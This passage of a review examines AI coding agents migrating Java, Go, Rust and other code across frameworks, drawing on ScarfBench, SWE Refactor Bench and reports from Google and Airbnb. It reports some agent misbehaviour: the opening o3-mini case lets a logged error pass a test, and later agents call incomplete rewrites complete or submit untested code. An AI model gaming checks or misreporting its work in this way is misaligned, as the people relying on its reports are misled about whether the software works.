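In the third case that May and colleagues describe, o3-mini upgraded Java and the Spring framework in ddd-leaven-v2, a sample business application, and fixed all the compilation errors. During one test, Spring raised an error because it had no definition for an object that tracks order shipments. The application's event system caught the error and logged it, so the test passed and the agent stopped. May and colleagues class this as gaming the checks, although the agent may have trusted the build's result. The build succeeded with the original tests in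 place, and only the drop in coverage revealed that the shipment tracker no longer worked.

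## Moving Java applications between Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus

Upgrading an application from Java 8 to Java 17 usually leaves it on the same framework. Moving it from Spring to Quarkus changes which framework creates the objects, opens the transactions and answers the web requests, so the code, build settings and configuration all have to change together. Pavuluri and colleagues built ScarfBench to measure how well coding agents do this. The best agent passed 15.3% of the tests on small applications and 12.2% on large ones. Only one of the 204 migration tasks produced an application that behaved exactly as it should.

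Many of the migrations failed for reasons that have little to do with a framework's rules, such as an application listening on a different port from the one the tests checked. Those scores therefore don't necessarily mean that models don't understand frameworks.

### How ScarfBench works

ScarfBench contains 34 applications, and experienced developers wrote each one in Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. Twenty-nine are small programs of roughly 500 to 2,000 lines, such as a shopping cart, an address book with a database or a chat bot, and each concentrates on one layer of an application. The other five are whole applications of about 6,000 to 62,000 lines, including a cargo tracker, a records system for a veterinary clinic and DayTrader, a stock-trading site.

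Each of the 34 applications can move in six directions between the three frameworks, which gives 204 tasks. An agent starts from one version and must produce another. According to IBM's *Quickstart Guide*, the benchmark's program copies the source application into a working directory, passes the agent the names of the two frameworks, and checks the result when the agent finishes.

To pass the check, the application must compile, then start in a container (an isolated environment with its own software), then pass its behavioural tests. If it fails to compile or start, all its tests count as failed. Pavuluri and colleagues chose this design because code that compiles may still not start or behave as before.

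The tests send web requests or operate the pages through an automated browser. The data set's public page, IBM's *Scarf Benchmark* (2026), lists 1,331 tests, while the counts in the research paper add up to 1,389. Each suite follows scenarios written in plain language. In one DayTrader scenario, a user buys 100 shares, and the site must create an order, charge a fee of $24.95, reduce the user's balance by the right amount and add the shares to the account.

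The actual test is much weaker. It tries to buy 10 shares and passes if the resulting page contains "order", "buy" or "confirmation". The Quarkus version also accepts "error". Neither version checks the balance, so a migration that charged the wrong amount or lost a transaction halfway could pass. Demanding checks in this scenario therefore can't explain a low score on ScarfBench, and a pass is weak evidence that the migrated code follows the rules that govern transactions.

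### From a three-line interface to a class

The three-line Spring component that became a fourteen-line Jakarta class is a repository, the part of a program that reads and writes database records. A simplified pair, for a table of share prices, shows what the extra lines do:

```java
// Spring
public interface QuoteRepository extends JpaRepository<Quote, String> {
    List<Quote> findByCompany(String company);
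}
```

```java
// Jakarta EE
@ApplicationScoped
public class QuoteRepository {
    @PersistenceContext
    EntityManager em;

    public List<Quote> findByCompany(String company) {
        return em.createQuery(
                "SELECT q FROM Quote q WHERE q.company = :company", Quote.class)
            .setParameter("company", company)
            .getResultList();
    }

    @Transactional
    public Quote save(Quote quote) {
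        return em.merge(quote);
    }
}
```

Spring builds the query from the method's name. `JpaRepository` also supplies a `save` method that runs in a transaction, although `save` doesn't appear in the interface. In the Jakarta version, the programmer has to write both the query and `save`. If the programmer forgets `@Transactional` on `save`, the code compiles and the application starts, but the first attempt to save a price fails unless the caller has already opened a transaction.

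The Jakarta version also needs a file called `persistence.xml` that tells the framework which database to use. Spring Boot, the usual way of setting up a Spring application, determines this from the installed libraries and a few settings. An agent that translates only the Java code will leave the file out. The agents' logs show this failure in an application that stopped at start-up because it could not find `/META-INF/persistence.xml`.

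Other parts need a new design. In DayTrader's Spring version, orders travel through a message queue. The experts' Quarkus version uses SmallRye Reactive Messaging, a library in which methods send and receive messages through named channels. Pavuluri and colleagues call this the riskiest part of the migration because the programming model changes along with the annotations.

### Compiling, starting and passing the tests

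Five agents attempted every task once with a written migration guide and once without. The guides helped agents compile and start applications more than they helped them pass tests. These are the results with guides, in percent:

| Agent and model | Small: compiled | Small: started | Small: tests passed | Whole: compiled | Whole: started | Whole: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 93 | 28 | 7 | 87 | 40 | 12 |
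| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87 | 61 | 15 | 53 | 7 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 79 | 52 | 14 | 27 | 10 | 2 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 72 | 52 | 14 | 57 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen CLI, Qwen3.5 397B | 74 | 36 | 11 | 50 | 10 | 3 |

Some of the compile figures are doubtful. Pavuluri and colleagues also break the results down by migration direction, and in that breakdown Claude Code's compile rates average only 69% for small applications and 63% for whole ones, lower than in the summary. Qwen's are also lower. The figures for starting and for passing tests match the summary.

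Compiling was a poor guide to whether an application worked. Gemini and GLM-5.1 compiled all five whole applications that had to move from Quarkus to Spring, but Gemini passed 1% of the tests and GLM-5.1 passed none. The other three agents each compiled only three applications but passed 8% or 9% of the tests. Each agent got one application to start, so any tests it passed came from that application.

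The instructions may explain part of this gap. In the guides' workflow, the agent compiles the code, fixes errors until the build succeeds and then writes a report. The short accompanying prompt included an instruction to "attempt compilation" but didn't mention starting the application. An agent that stopped after a clean build had therefore done roughly what the guide required. The prompt used without guides did include instructions to run and test the application.

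Many applications also seem to have worked in part. Of the small applications Gemini moved from Spring to Quarkus, 76% started. Gemini passed 49% of all the tests in that direction, so the applications that started must have passed roughly two thirds of theirs. Yet across all agents only one task ended with every test passing, which is surprising for programs as small as a greeting service. Perhaps some tests check details of the experts' version that an agent could not have known.

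### Why Jakarta EE is the hardest target

Agents passed only 2% of the tests when they moved an application to Jakarta EE, compared with 12% for Spring and 14% for Quarkus. More than half of the migrations to Jakarta EE (57%) didn't compile, compared with 13% for Spring and 28% for Quarkus. Pavuluri and colleagues suggest that Jakarta's conventions for packaging and server configuration differ most from what the models have learned.

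An application written to the Jakarta EE standards needs a server that implements them, while Spring Boot and Quarkus can build a program with the server already inside. For Jakarta applications, ScarfBench uses Open Liberty, an open-source server from IBM. According to IBM, the benchmark launches these applications with the command `liberty:run`, which works only if the project's build file includes the Liberty plugin. Some migrated projects didn't include it, and the build stopped with "No plugin found for prefix 'liberty'". The guides named Open Liberty, so agents that had a guide didn't have to guess the server.

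In other runs, the server was still downloading parts of Jakarta EE when the 90-second startup limit ran out. This may be why Claude Code compiled 59% of the small applications it moved to Jakarta EE but started none of them, while Gemini started 66%. Timeouts and other network problems made up 40% of Claude Code's failures to start small applications, a far larger share than for any other agent.

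The breakdown by direction complicates the claim that Jakarta is hard as a target. These are averages over the five agents, for small applications and with guides:

| Direction | Compiled | Started | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring to Quarkus | 82% | 59% | 33% |
| Quarkus to Spring | 88% | 63% | 30% |
| Jakarta EE to Spring | 95% | 43% | 3% |
| Jakarta EE to Quarkus | 85% | 44% | 3% |
| Spring to Jakarta EE | 52% | 36% | 2% |
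| Quarkus to Jakarta EE | 48% | 30% | 3% |

Jakarta is by far the hardest framework to compile for, but agents passed just as few tests when they moved an application away from Jakarta as when they moved one to it. The averages for Spring and Quarkus as targets don't show this, because each combines about 30% of tests passed on moves between Spring and Quarkus with 3% on moves from Jakarta.

Applications migrated from Jakarta with the guides could compile and start but still fail almost every test. A general failure to understand Spring or Quarkus is unlikely to be the cause, because it would also have hurt migrations between those two. Without the guides, agents starting from Jakarta got far fewer applications running (14% to 20%) but passed more tests (7% to 9%). This suggests a specific fault in the runs with guides, possibly a wrong port.

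### Port 9080

A port is a number that identifies a service on a computer, and a client needs the right one to reach it. Open Liberty listens on port 9080 by default, but the ScarfBench tests connect to port 8080. An application on the wrong port fails all its tests, however good its code is. Pavuluri and colleagues report that this mismatch is the most common single bug among configuration failures at start-up, and that it also appears among failures at the test stage.

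In the logged example, the migrated application had kept port 9080 from Liberty's configuration. An agent that carries over a port setting is arguably following the prompt, which includes an instruction to preserve behaviour. The prompt names the two frameworks but no port, and IBM describes a set-up in which the benchmark gives the agent only the working directory and the framework names. The guides have a separate configuration file, which may have covered ports. If it didn't, an agent could have worked out the expected port only from the project's files.

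The problem here is missing context, as with the database number in redis-py's shared fixture. A person doing the migration would ask which port to use, or find out the first time somebody tried to open the site.

### Sorting the thirteen kinds of failure

Experts read failed migrations and listed the types of failure. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then labelled every failed run, and the experts settled their disagreements. The models agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but nobody measured how often both mislabelled the same run.

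The thirteen categories below cover the stage at which a run first failed. The percentages show each category's share of the failures at that stage on small applications, ranging from the lowest of the five agents to the highest. The last column is an interpretation based on the logged examples.

| Stage and category | Share | Logged example | Likely kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build: dependency resolution | 27–79% | A library version that doesn't exist, or an unreachable download server | Wrong fact, or environment |
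| Build: code compilation | 1–48% | `jakarta.websocket` package missing | Missing library or wrong API |
| Build: Maven plugin | 16–23% | Liberty plugin not declared | Convention |
| Build: project structure | 4–9% | Build command names a module that the agent had removed | Convention |
| Start: configuration | 22–50% | Port 9080 | Convention, sometimes semantics |
| Start: missing resource or file | 14–40% | No `persistence.xml`, or a launch command looking for the wrong file type | Semantics or convention |
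| Start: network or timeout | 4–40% | Server still installing after 90 seconds | Environment |
| Start: container exits | 4–21% | Launch script for a different build tool | Convention |
| Start: objects, database or classes | 4–17% | No object of the required type | Mostly semantics |
| Test: network or infrastructure | 33–62% | Port 9080 again, or HTML where the test expects JSON data | Convention or environment |
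| Test: address not found | 15–37% | No page at `/order.xhtml` | Semantics or unfinished work |
| Test: wrong content | 19–25% | Input rejected that the old version accepted | Semantics or unfinished work |
| Test: server error | 0–10% | Unhandled exception | Unclear |

The clearest failures of framework semantics are in the category about objects. In one run, a migrated Spring application had two classes called `StatusResource`. Java allows this if they are in different packages, but Spring names each object after its class without the package, so the names collided and the application didn't start. In another run, two objects could each serve as an `Executor`, which runs tasks in the background, and CDI does not choose between equal candidates. Both programs were valid Java, so an agent copying the surface form of the code would have had no reason to notice a problem.

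Such failures were a small part of the total on small applications, but they made up 20% to 39% of the failures to start on whole applications. This is what one would expect if agents struggle more as the number of connected objects grows. However, the category also includes refused database connections and libraries missing at run time, and Pavuluri and colleagues' percentages don't separate these from the errors about objects.

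A 404 error, which means that a web address doesn't exist, can come from misunderstanding a framework's rules, because Spring, Jakarta and Quarkus connect addresses to methods through different annotations and settings. In the `/order.xhtml` example, however, the error occurred because the agent converted the application's web service, which looked like Java code, but never carried over its pages. Agents also left work unfinished in SWE-Bench ProMax.

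The convention about project structure seems the harshest. An agent merged the modules of an application called roster into fewer modules, but the benchmark's build command still referred to one of the old ones. IBM reports in its release notes that the benchmark's developers had also merged modules in two versions of the coffee-shop application. Merging modules can therefore be sensible, but an agent that does it has to know which command will build the result.

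The categories describe only failed runs, so they cannot show whether a model knew a rule and failed to apply it. It would help to know how many agents ran their applications, because errors about colliding or missing objects appear at start-up and usually include the names of the classes involved.

Pavuluri and colleagues conclude that agents reliably translate a framework's API in the source code but rarely rebuild the application's behaviour in the new framework. The evidence for reliable API translation is weak for migrations to Jakarta, more than half of which didn't compile. On behaviour, their failure analysis shows only that agents often produced applications that didn't run or didn't behave correctly in the benchmark's environment, and that misapplied framework rules caused some unknown share of these failures.

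### How far to trust the scores

Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, and there are only five whole applications in each direction, so luck matters a good deal. One more application that starts raises that direction's startup rate by 20 points. Claude Code's leading score of 12.2% on whole applications comes largely from migrating Spring to Quarkus, where it passed 50% of the tests, compared with between 0% and 9% in the other five directions. A second run could give quite a different average.

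Scoring by stages lowers the results, because a migration with hundreds of correct changes and one missing plugin gets the same zero as an application the agent hardly touched. This is reasonable for judging whether a company could use the result, but it makes the scores a poor measure of how many framework rules the agent got right. Pavuluri and colleagues also found runs that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failed, and left them out of the failure analysis. If the pass rates still count those runs as failures, they are somewhat too low.

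Differences between the versions also limit what an agent could have reproduced. The Jakarta version of the clinic application stores details such as e-mail addresses that the Spring and Quarkus versions lack, and it has 36 tests where each of the others has 13. Pavuluri and colleagues compare the versions only on the interface they share, but if any of the extra tests depend on the extra details, an agent starting from Spring couldn't pass them. Another small program sends e-mail through a Jakarta feature for running methods in the background. Quarkus doesn't support that feature, so even the experts' Quarkus version has only one working test, while the Jakarta version has eleven.

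Memorisation could have raised the scores. The applications come from public code, including the official Jakarta EE examples and Spring's PetClinic, and the models had probably seen much of it in training. However, moves into Jakarta EE had some of the worst results, even though the original Jakarta EE code of many of the small programs is public, which suggests that recall did not help much.

The agents also spent little on each task. Pavuluri and colleagues estimate that the runs with guides cost about $1,480, or $1.45 per migration, and describe their results as limited by computing effort. With repeated attempts or a chance to respond to failed tests, the agents might have fixed many of the faults that produce an error message.

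The models tested date from early 2026, and several stronger ones have followed. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) tests whether models can build web applications from scratch. Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 83.52% on 3 December 2026, at an average cost of $22.13 per test. A new application has no old behaviour to preserve, so the score doesn't carry over to migration. But it suggests that current agents can build web applications that start and respond, which most of the applications in ScarfBench failed to do. Testing whether agents also preserve transaction behaviour when migrating from Quarkus to Spring would require a stricter check than looking for the word "order" on a page.

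## Replacing the technology under a whole repository

A stricter test than ScarfBench's search for the word "order" would catch more broken migrations, but it wouldn't show that the agent had migrated anything. An agent that returns the original program unchanged passes every behavioural test. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls this flaw Blindness.

Adding more tests doesn't show whether the code has been migrated if their expected answers come from the original code, because the original passes them all. Bug-fixing benchmarks avoid this problem because at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it, whereas in a migration every test passes at the start. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* makes the same point about refactoring, where unchanged code preserves behaviour but hasn't been refactored.

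Testing a program only on the new system can miss breakage on the original one. *OS-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents adapt software to another operating system. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through Claude Code, passed the new system's tests on 50 of 91 Linux tasks, but the program still worked on its original system in only 22 of those 50.

Hong and colleagues therefore set two conditions. First, the delivered program must be built with the new technology, and the old one must be gone from both the repository and the build. Second, everything observable from outside the program must stay the same.

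### Three stages and a score

SWE Refactor Bench has 20 tasks based on real open-source projects, such as the SQLite database and the zlib compression library. Seven tasks replace the programming language, seven the framework, three the platform the program runs on and three the tools that build it. The agent gets the whole repository, written requirements and the tools for both technologies. It has 6 to 30 hours, depending on the task, and no internet access. It can build and run the original without limit, but it never sees the questions or checks used to score it.

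Hong and colleagues score the result in three stages:

- **Audit.** A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and answers between five and ten questions about the task, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority counts. One failed question fails the migration.
- **Fixed checks.** The program must reproduce answers recorded from the original. There are 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks, and a single miss fails the migration.
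- **Agents hunting for differences.** Six coding agents get both versions and one hour each. A difference counts only if the agent hands in a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the new version.

A migration that fails either of the first two stages scores 0. For the rest, s is the number of hunting agents that found no difference:

score = 0.4 + 0.6 × s/6

If two of the six agents find a difference, s is 4 and the score is 0.8. Hong and colleagues accept a migration only if all six agents find no difference.

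A model's overall score is its average over the 20 tasks, out of 100. Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 47.0, at its second-highest effort setting, or 940 points in total. Five accepted migrations earned 500 of those points. Six more migrations earned 240 points for passing the first two stages and 200 for the 20 of their 36 hunts that found nothing. The other nine scored zero.

The audit seems fairly reliable. Two researchers from outside the project judged 156 of the runs by the same criteria and agreed with the model on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model was stricter, and 12 of those 14 runs would have failed the fixed checks anyway.

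The result of the third stage depends heavily on which agents search for differences. Two of the six agents used Claude Opus 5, and each found a difference in more than half of the migrations it examined. The other four each found one in 22% to 26%. Without the two stronger agents, Hong and colleagues would have accepted 46 migrations instead of 28, so acceptance means only that these agents found no difference in an hour.

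### Where the runs stopped

Hong and colleagues ran eight models at various effort settings, for 520 runs in all. They accepted the solutions from 28 runs (5.4%), and 13 of the 20 tasks had no accepted solution.

| Technology replaced | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every check | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 |
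| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 |

Another 30 runs, the cases of Blindness, passed every check but failed the audit. The opposite failure was far more common, as 252 runs migrated the code but changed the program's behaviour.

In the framework tasks, agents seldom avoided the new framework. Most of them adopted it and then got at least one check wrong:

| Application | Frameworks | Lines of code | Checks | Passed the audit, of 26 | Also passed every check | Accepted |
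|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-upload server | gorilla/mux to net/http (Go) | 803 | 485 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| ChartMuseum, a package store | Gin to chi (Go) | 5,401 | 11,429 | 25 | 6 | 3 |
| Conduit, a blogging site | Vue to React (JavaScript) | 2,261 | 21,769 | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| miniserve, a file server | actix-web to axum (Rust) | 3,484 | 12,466 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| httpbin, a service for testing web requests | Flask to Starlette (Python) | 2,455 | 2,830 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
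| json-server, a stand-in web service | Express to Fastify (JavaScript) | 2,992 | 6,760 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| GraphHopper, a route planner | Dropwizard to Spring Boot (Java) | 94,766 | 113 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 14 accepted migrations came from the smallest program, an upload server that moved to Go's standard library. On the other six tasks, Hong and colleagues accepted 5 of 156 runs. The number of checks can't fully explain the difference, since GraphHopper had only 113 and none of its nine real migrations passed them all.

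### What the old framework had been doing

Hong and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the framework tasks to work the old framework did implicitly, such as presenting errors and converting parameters.

The Vue version of Conduit redirects visitors from `/` to `/#/`. The router usually used with Vue 2 puts the current page's path after a `#` by default, so an application can behave this way even if none of its code specifies it. Four models produced React versions that stayed at `/`. Each passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks but scored zero.

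Hong and colleagues write that this change breaks every bookmark and shared link, but that seems unlikely because only one check failed. If the React versions had dropped `#` from all their addresses, other checks would probably have failed too. More likely, the models kept the `#` addresses and missed only that the old router also rewrites the opening address.

The difference in ChartMuseum is smaller still. The server accepts uploads either as a web form or as a raw file, and it tells them apart by a line in the request called Content-Type. These two lines differ by one space:

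```
Content-Type: multipart/form-data; boundary=abc
Content-Type: multipart/form-data ; boundary=abc
```

Gin cuts the Content-Type value at the first space or semicolon, so it reads `multipart/form-data` whether or not there is a space before the semicolon. A migrated version cut the value only at the semicolon. If there is a space before the semicolon, that version keeps it, the value no longer matches, and the upload goes to the code for raw files. None of the 11,429 fixed checks covered this case, because the task's author didn't know Gin behaved this way. One of the hunting agents found it.

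A language's standard library can hide behaviour in the same way. The YAML parser go-yaml relies on Go's date function, which accepts a comma as well as a point before fractions of a second. An agent that rewrote the parser in Zig didn't reproduce this, so its version treated a date such as `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as plain text.

With redis-py, the models never saw the file that set up the database. These agents, by contrast, presumably had Gin's source code on disk, because Go compiles its libraries from source and their container had to build ChartMuseum without a network. They could have read the rule there, but nothing in the application pointed to it, and an engineer who knew both frameworks well might not have looked either.

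### C code written in Rust

One of the language tasks produced the reverse result. The agents had to rewrite cmark, a C library that parses the Markdown text format, in Rust. Five of the 26 runs passed all 4,184 behaviour checks, but the audit rejected all five.

C programmers reserve and release memory by hand, and mistakes there cause crashes and security holes. Rust's compiler prevents most of them by tracking which part of a program owns each piece of memory, except in code marked `unsafe`. A made-up example shows what a transliteration does with this:

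```rust
// C:  struct node { struct node *next; char *text; };

// Transliterated
struct Node { next: *mut Node, text: *mut c_char }

// Idiomatic
struct Node { next: Option<Box<Node>>, text: String }
```

The transliterated version keeps C's raw pointers (`*mut`), which the compiler doesn't check. In the idiomatic version, each node owns its text and the node after it, and Rust frees the memory when the owner is dropped. Both versions can give the same output for every document.

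The five cmark runs followed the first pattern. In one, by Claude Opus 5, the Rust code kept the C code's pointers, names and order, and the auditing model described it as "the original transliterated into unsafe Rust". The code passed the audit's other seven questions, including those on whether any C remained.

Hong and colleagues count these five among the runs that skipped the migration. That is harsh on an agent that had replaced a C library of more than 22,000 lines, and "skipped" better describes agents that renamed a C file or wrapped the old code in a thin layer of Rust. They summarise the question these runs failed as whether Rust is the implementation, and read literally, it was. Some `unsafe` code was also unavoidable, because other C programs still had to be able to call the library. But a human judge also rejected at least four of the five, and a team moving to Rust for memory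 safety would have gained very little.

Six other runs passed the audit, so the five runs don't show that the models couldn't write idiomatic Rust. But each of those six failed at least one check, and no run passed the audit and every check. Copying the structure was therefore the safer way to keep the behaviour, much as Claude Sonnet 4 passed most often when it left the unittest class in place.

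### The last one per cent

Models have only recently come this close to succeeding. *Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models on translating code between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. The models got between 2.1% and 47.3% right, with GPT-4 the best, and 78% of the failures did not compile. On two real projects, GPT-4 scored 8.1% and the other six models scored zero. The 8.1% overstates GPT-4's success, because it counts three simple files out of 37 that compiled, and neither translated project got as far as running its tests. Pan and colleagues sorted GPT-4's mistakes into 15 categories, such as unsuitable data types and library functions with no exact equivalent.

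By 2026 the typical failure had changed, and many runs fell just short of passing every check. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit in SWE Refactor Bench, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but 26% passed them all. Across the benchmark, 18 runs failed exactly one check. Kimi K3 passed 93.9% of the checks on average and Claude Opus 5 about 93%.

All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for a library that thousands of other programs call, but it is a poor measure of understanding, as is ScarfBench's scoring by stages.

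The misses could show shallow understanding, or they could just involve details that nobody had written down. Some are clearly obscure, like Gin's treatment of a space, but others would have been visible to anyone who compared the results. When five models moved the build of PyCryptodome, an encryption library for Python, to a new tool, each passed 380 of 381 checks but produced a package with an empty description, which would have left its public web page blank.

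assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes experiments that may explain why agents overlook such things. The experimenters removed one behavioural check from a finished refactoring of a production codebase and gave agents the code with a log of the work. When the refactoring had only moved code to new files, the agents restored the missing check in 36 of 36 sessions. After a 2,782-line rewrite they did so in 8 of 74, and often reported that the work was complete. In a rewrite that kept each old check as a separate rule, they restored it in 11 of 11. The experimenters caution that they didn't isolate the cause, but the pattern suggests that agents check their work by lining up old code with new. If so, a transliteration is easy to check and a redesign is hard. A framework's default is harder still, since the old application may contain no line to compare.

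The best evidence that many of the misses come from not looking is from Claude Opus 5, which wrote 38 of the migrations that reached the third stage. When the same model later searched those migrations for differences, with an hour for each attempt, it found one in 41% of its attempts. It could evidently find differences that it had left in the code it handed in. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an agent searching for differences needs to find only one, while a migrating agent has to avoid them all.

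The results also depend on how the work is organised. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) compares a single agent with a pipeline in which some agents write behavioural tests for the original program, using the same model and the same 40 repositories for both. The single agent's versions passed 68% of the tests that the originals passed, and the pipeline's passed 88%.

A migration between two machine-learning frameworks gives the most favourable picture of what models know. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 move 12 small repositories from PyTorch to JAX on the same kind of hardware. The two frameworks organise programs differently, since a PyTorch model is an object that holds its own numerical weights and a JAX model is a function that receives them. GPT-5.5 passed 116 of 117 checks and got 11 of the 12 repositories entirely right. There were only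 about ten checks per repository, but they were demanding. For example, both versions had to compute the same outputs and gradients from the same weights.

The agents did much worse when the code also had to move from ordinary graphics processors to Google's TPU chips and reach the original's published result. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 15 of 20 repositories and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9, while the seven agents together succeeded on 44 of 140 attempts. Cai and colleagues found that Opus ran the original experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before submitting its code. On one repository, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that the full run would take a few hours and submitted its code without running it.

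### What more reasoning effort changed

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before and between actions. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, with 20 runs at each setting:

| Effort | Average share of checks passed | Passed the audit and every check | Accepted | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92.5% | 5 | 2 | 20.5 | $35 |
| Medium | 92.7% | 7 | 2 | 28.5 | $38 |
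| High | 92.8% | 8 | 4 | 34.5 | $56 |
| Extra high | 92.8% | 11 | 5 | 47.0 | $75 |
| Maximum | 91.9% | 7 | 3 | 31.0 | $72 |

The score more than doubled between low and extra-high reasoning effort, while the average share of checks passed hardly changed. The extra reasoning seems to have removed the last few errors from migrations that were already nearly right. A model has the same knowledge of Gin or Vue at every setting, so at least some of the errors at low effort did not come from gaps in knowledge.

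The fall at maximum effort may be chance, since it amounts to four fewer migrations out of 20 reaching the third stage, and Hong and colleagues ran each task only once per setting. Claude Sonnet 5's scores showed no trend, going from 4.0 at low effort to 15.0 at medium and 8.5 at maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol rose, with a dip on the way, from 4.0 with no reasoning to 28.5 at maximum, which cost $143.50 per task. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, newer Claude and GPT-6 models improved with every step in effort. Opus gained 17 points between low and medium effort but only 4 between high and extra high.

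### Newer models and human engineers

The eight models in SWE Refactor Bench were all released by August 2026, and stronger ones have followed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested some of these newer models on 100 changes that practising engineers had requested in large, unfamiliar codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Qwen 3.8 Max, the only model in both studies, scored between 32% and 34% in ExpertCrowd-SWE and 10.0 in SWE Refactor Bench. The newer models would probably also do better than Qwen on whole-repository migrations, but the scores don't show by how much, because Pigott's tasks aren't migrations and earn partial credit.

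It is also unclear how well a person would do, because Hong and colleagues report no attempts by human engineers. They supply no reference solutions and confirmed only that each original program passes its own checks. Agents have shown that seven of the tasks are possible, but for the other 13, nobody has shown that a real migration can pass every check and get past the six hunting agents.

The nearest human baseline is Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), in which engineers and agents redesigned the live-collaboration system of Proof, a document product that kept crashing. Two senior engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 63. The comparison covers only two people and one codebase, and the task was to fix a failing design, whereas a migration has to reproduce a working one.

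## Migrations carried out in companies and open-source projects

SWE Refactor Bench scores the code an agent submits after working alone. At companies, engineers choose the task, build checks around the model and fix its mistakes, so a company's success rate reflects the whole process, including the engineers' work.

### Widening IDs at Google

Google's programs identify many things by number, and some of the older IDs are 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. Before an ID runs out of values, developers have to widen it to 64 bits everywhere it appears. Doing this by hand for a single ID once took Google's developers about two years. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers widened 39 IDs in twelve months with a language model's help.

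This job doesn't involve a new framework, and most of the edits are simple. Some are not. In the paper's example, a toy shop uses the first bit of a toy's ID to mark toys made after 2024:

```java
return firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31);
```

In a 64-bit number the first bit is 63 places from the end, so the 31 has to become 63. The old line still compiles, and a text search for `getToyId` finds it but doesn't show that the 31 is wrong.

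The system runs every night and works through these steps:

1. An index of Google's codebase lists every place that refers to the ID, then the places that refer to those, up to five steps away. The list is deliberately too long.
2. Simple rules sort the places into those that need a change, those that don't and those that might. Developers look at whatever the rules can't settle.
3. The model, a version of Gemini trained further on Google's own code, receives the whole file, the suggested line numbers and a short instruction in English. It makes three attempts at each file.
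4. Six checks follow, with the cheapest first. The model must have returned an answer, changed more than the spacing, and produced code that parses. The model must also confirm, when asked separately, that the change was necessary. Then the code must build and pass its tests.
5. Developers inspect the changes, correct them or write their own, and send them to the owners of the code for approval.

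The owners accepted 595 code changes:

| Who wrote the change | Code changes |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 (36%) |
| The model, with corrections by a developer | 229 (38%) |
| A developer alone | 152 (26%) |

The model generated 74.45% of the changes at least in part, but developers corrected more than half of those. It also made 69.46% of the 93,574 "edits", which are single characters added, removed or replaced. This measure gives more weight to long, mechanical changes. The prompt asked for large IDs in tests, and changing a test's ID from 1 to 1000000000000 counts as twelve edits, while correcting 31 to 63 counts as two. The researchers also counted the model's edits before developers made their corrections, so the model's share includes text that developers later deleted.

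The 152 changes that developers wrote alone can't all be counted as misunderstandings by the model. Some files were too long for it, some test suites were already failing for other reasons, and it had been trained on too little code in Dart, one of the languages involved. Sometimes it only reformatted a file or added comments.

The study is good evidence that the process produced code people would accept, since 306 reviewers in 149 teams took part, but much weaker evidence about speed. The three developers, who had helped to shape the system, estimated that it halved migration time, but nobody timed the work. Ziftci and colleagues also point out that they ran no controlled comparison and studied only one type of migration.

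### Airbnb's tests

Airbnb's migration was closer to a change of framework. Its engineers moved tests for React, a JavaScript framework for building web pages out of components, from a tool called Enzyme to another called React Testing Library. An Enzyme test can look inside a component, while a React Testing Library test checks the page that the component produces. A simple pair for a button that counts clicks shows the difference:

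```javascript
// Enzyme
const wrapper = shallow(<Counter />);
wrapper.find('button').simulate('click');
expect(wrapper.state('count')).toBe(1);

// React Testing Library
render(<Counter />);
fireEvent.click(screen.getByRole('button'));
expect(screen.getByText('1')).toBeInTheDocument();
```

The call to `state('count')` has no counterpart in the second version. Whoever converts the test has to read the component to find out where the count appears on the page.

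Airbnb had nearly 3,500 test files to migrate and expected the work to take a year and a half of engineering time. Its engineers finished in six weeks, according to Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*. A script had the model rewrite each file, ran the tests, and checked the code's style and types. When a test or check failed, the script sent the model the error messages and the current file and tried again, up to a set limit.

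Retrying was enough for simple files. For harder ones, the engineers put more of the project into the prompt, such as the component's source code and good tests from the same directory. These prompts grew to between 40,000 and 100,000 tokens and could include 50 related files. Covey-Brandt thought that choosing the right files mattered more than the wording of the prompt.

The first full run converted 75% of the files in four hours. The engineers then spent four days looking for common failures, adjusting the prompts and scripts, and rerunning the remaining files, which brought the total to 97%. By then the model had tried some files 50 to 100 times. People finished the last files, just under 100, in another week, starting from the model's failed versions.

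A file counted as converted when it passed the automatic checks. Covey-Brandt reports that the new tests preserved the intent of the old ones and kept overall code coverage the same, but doesn't explain how anyone checked the intent. As with the pytest conversions, unchanged coverage doesn't show that a test still checks as much as before.

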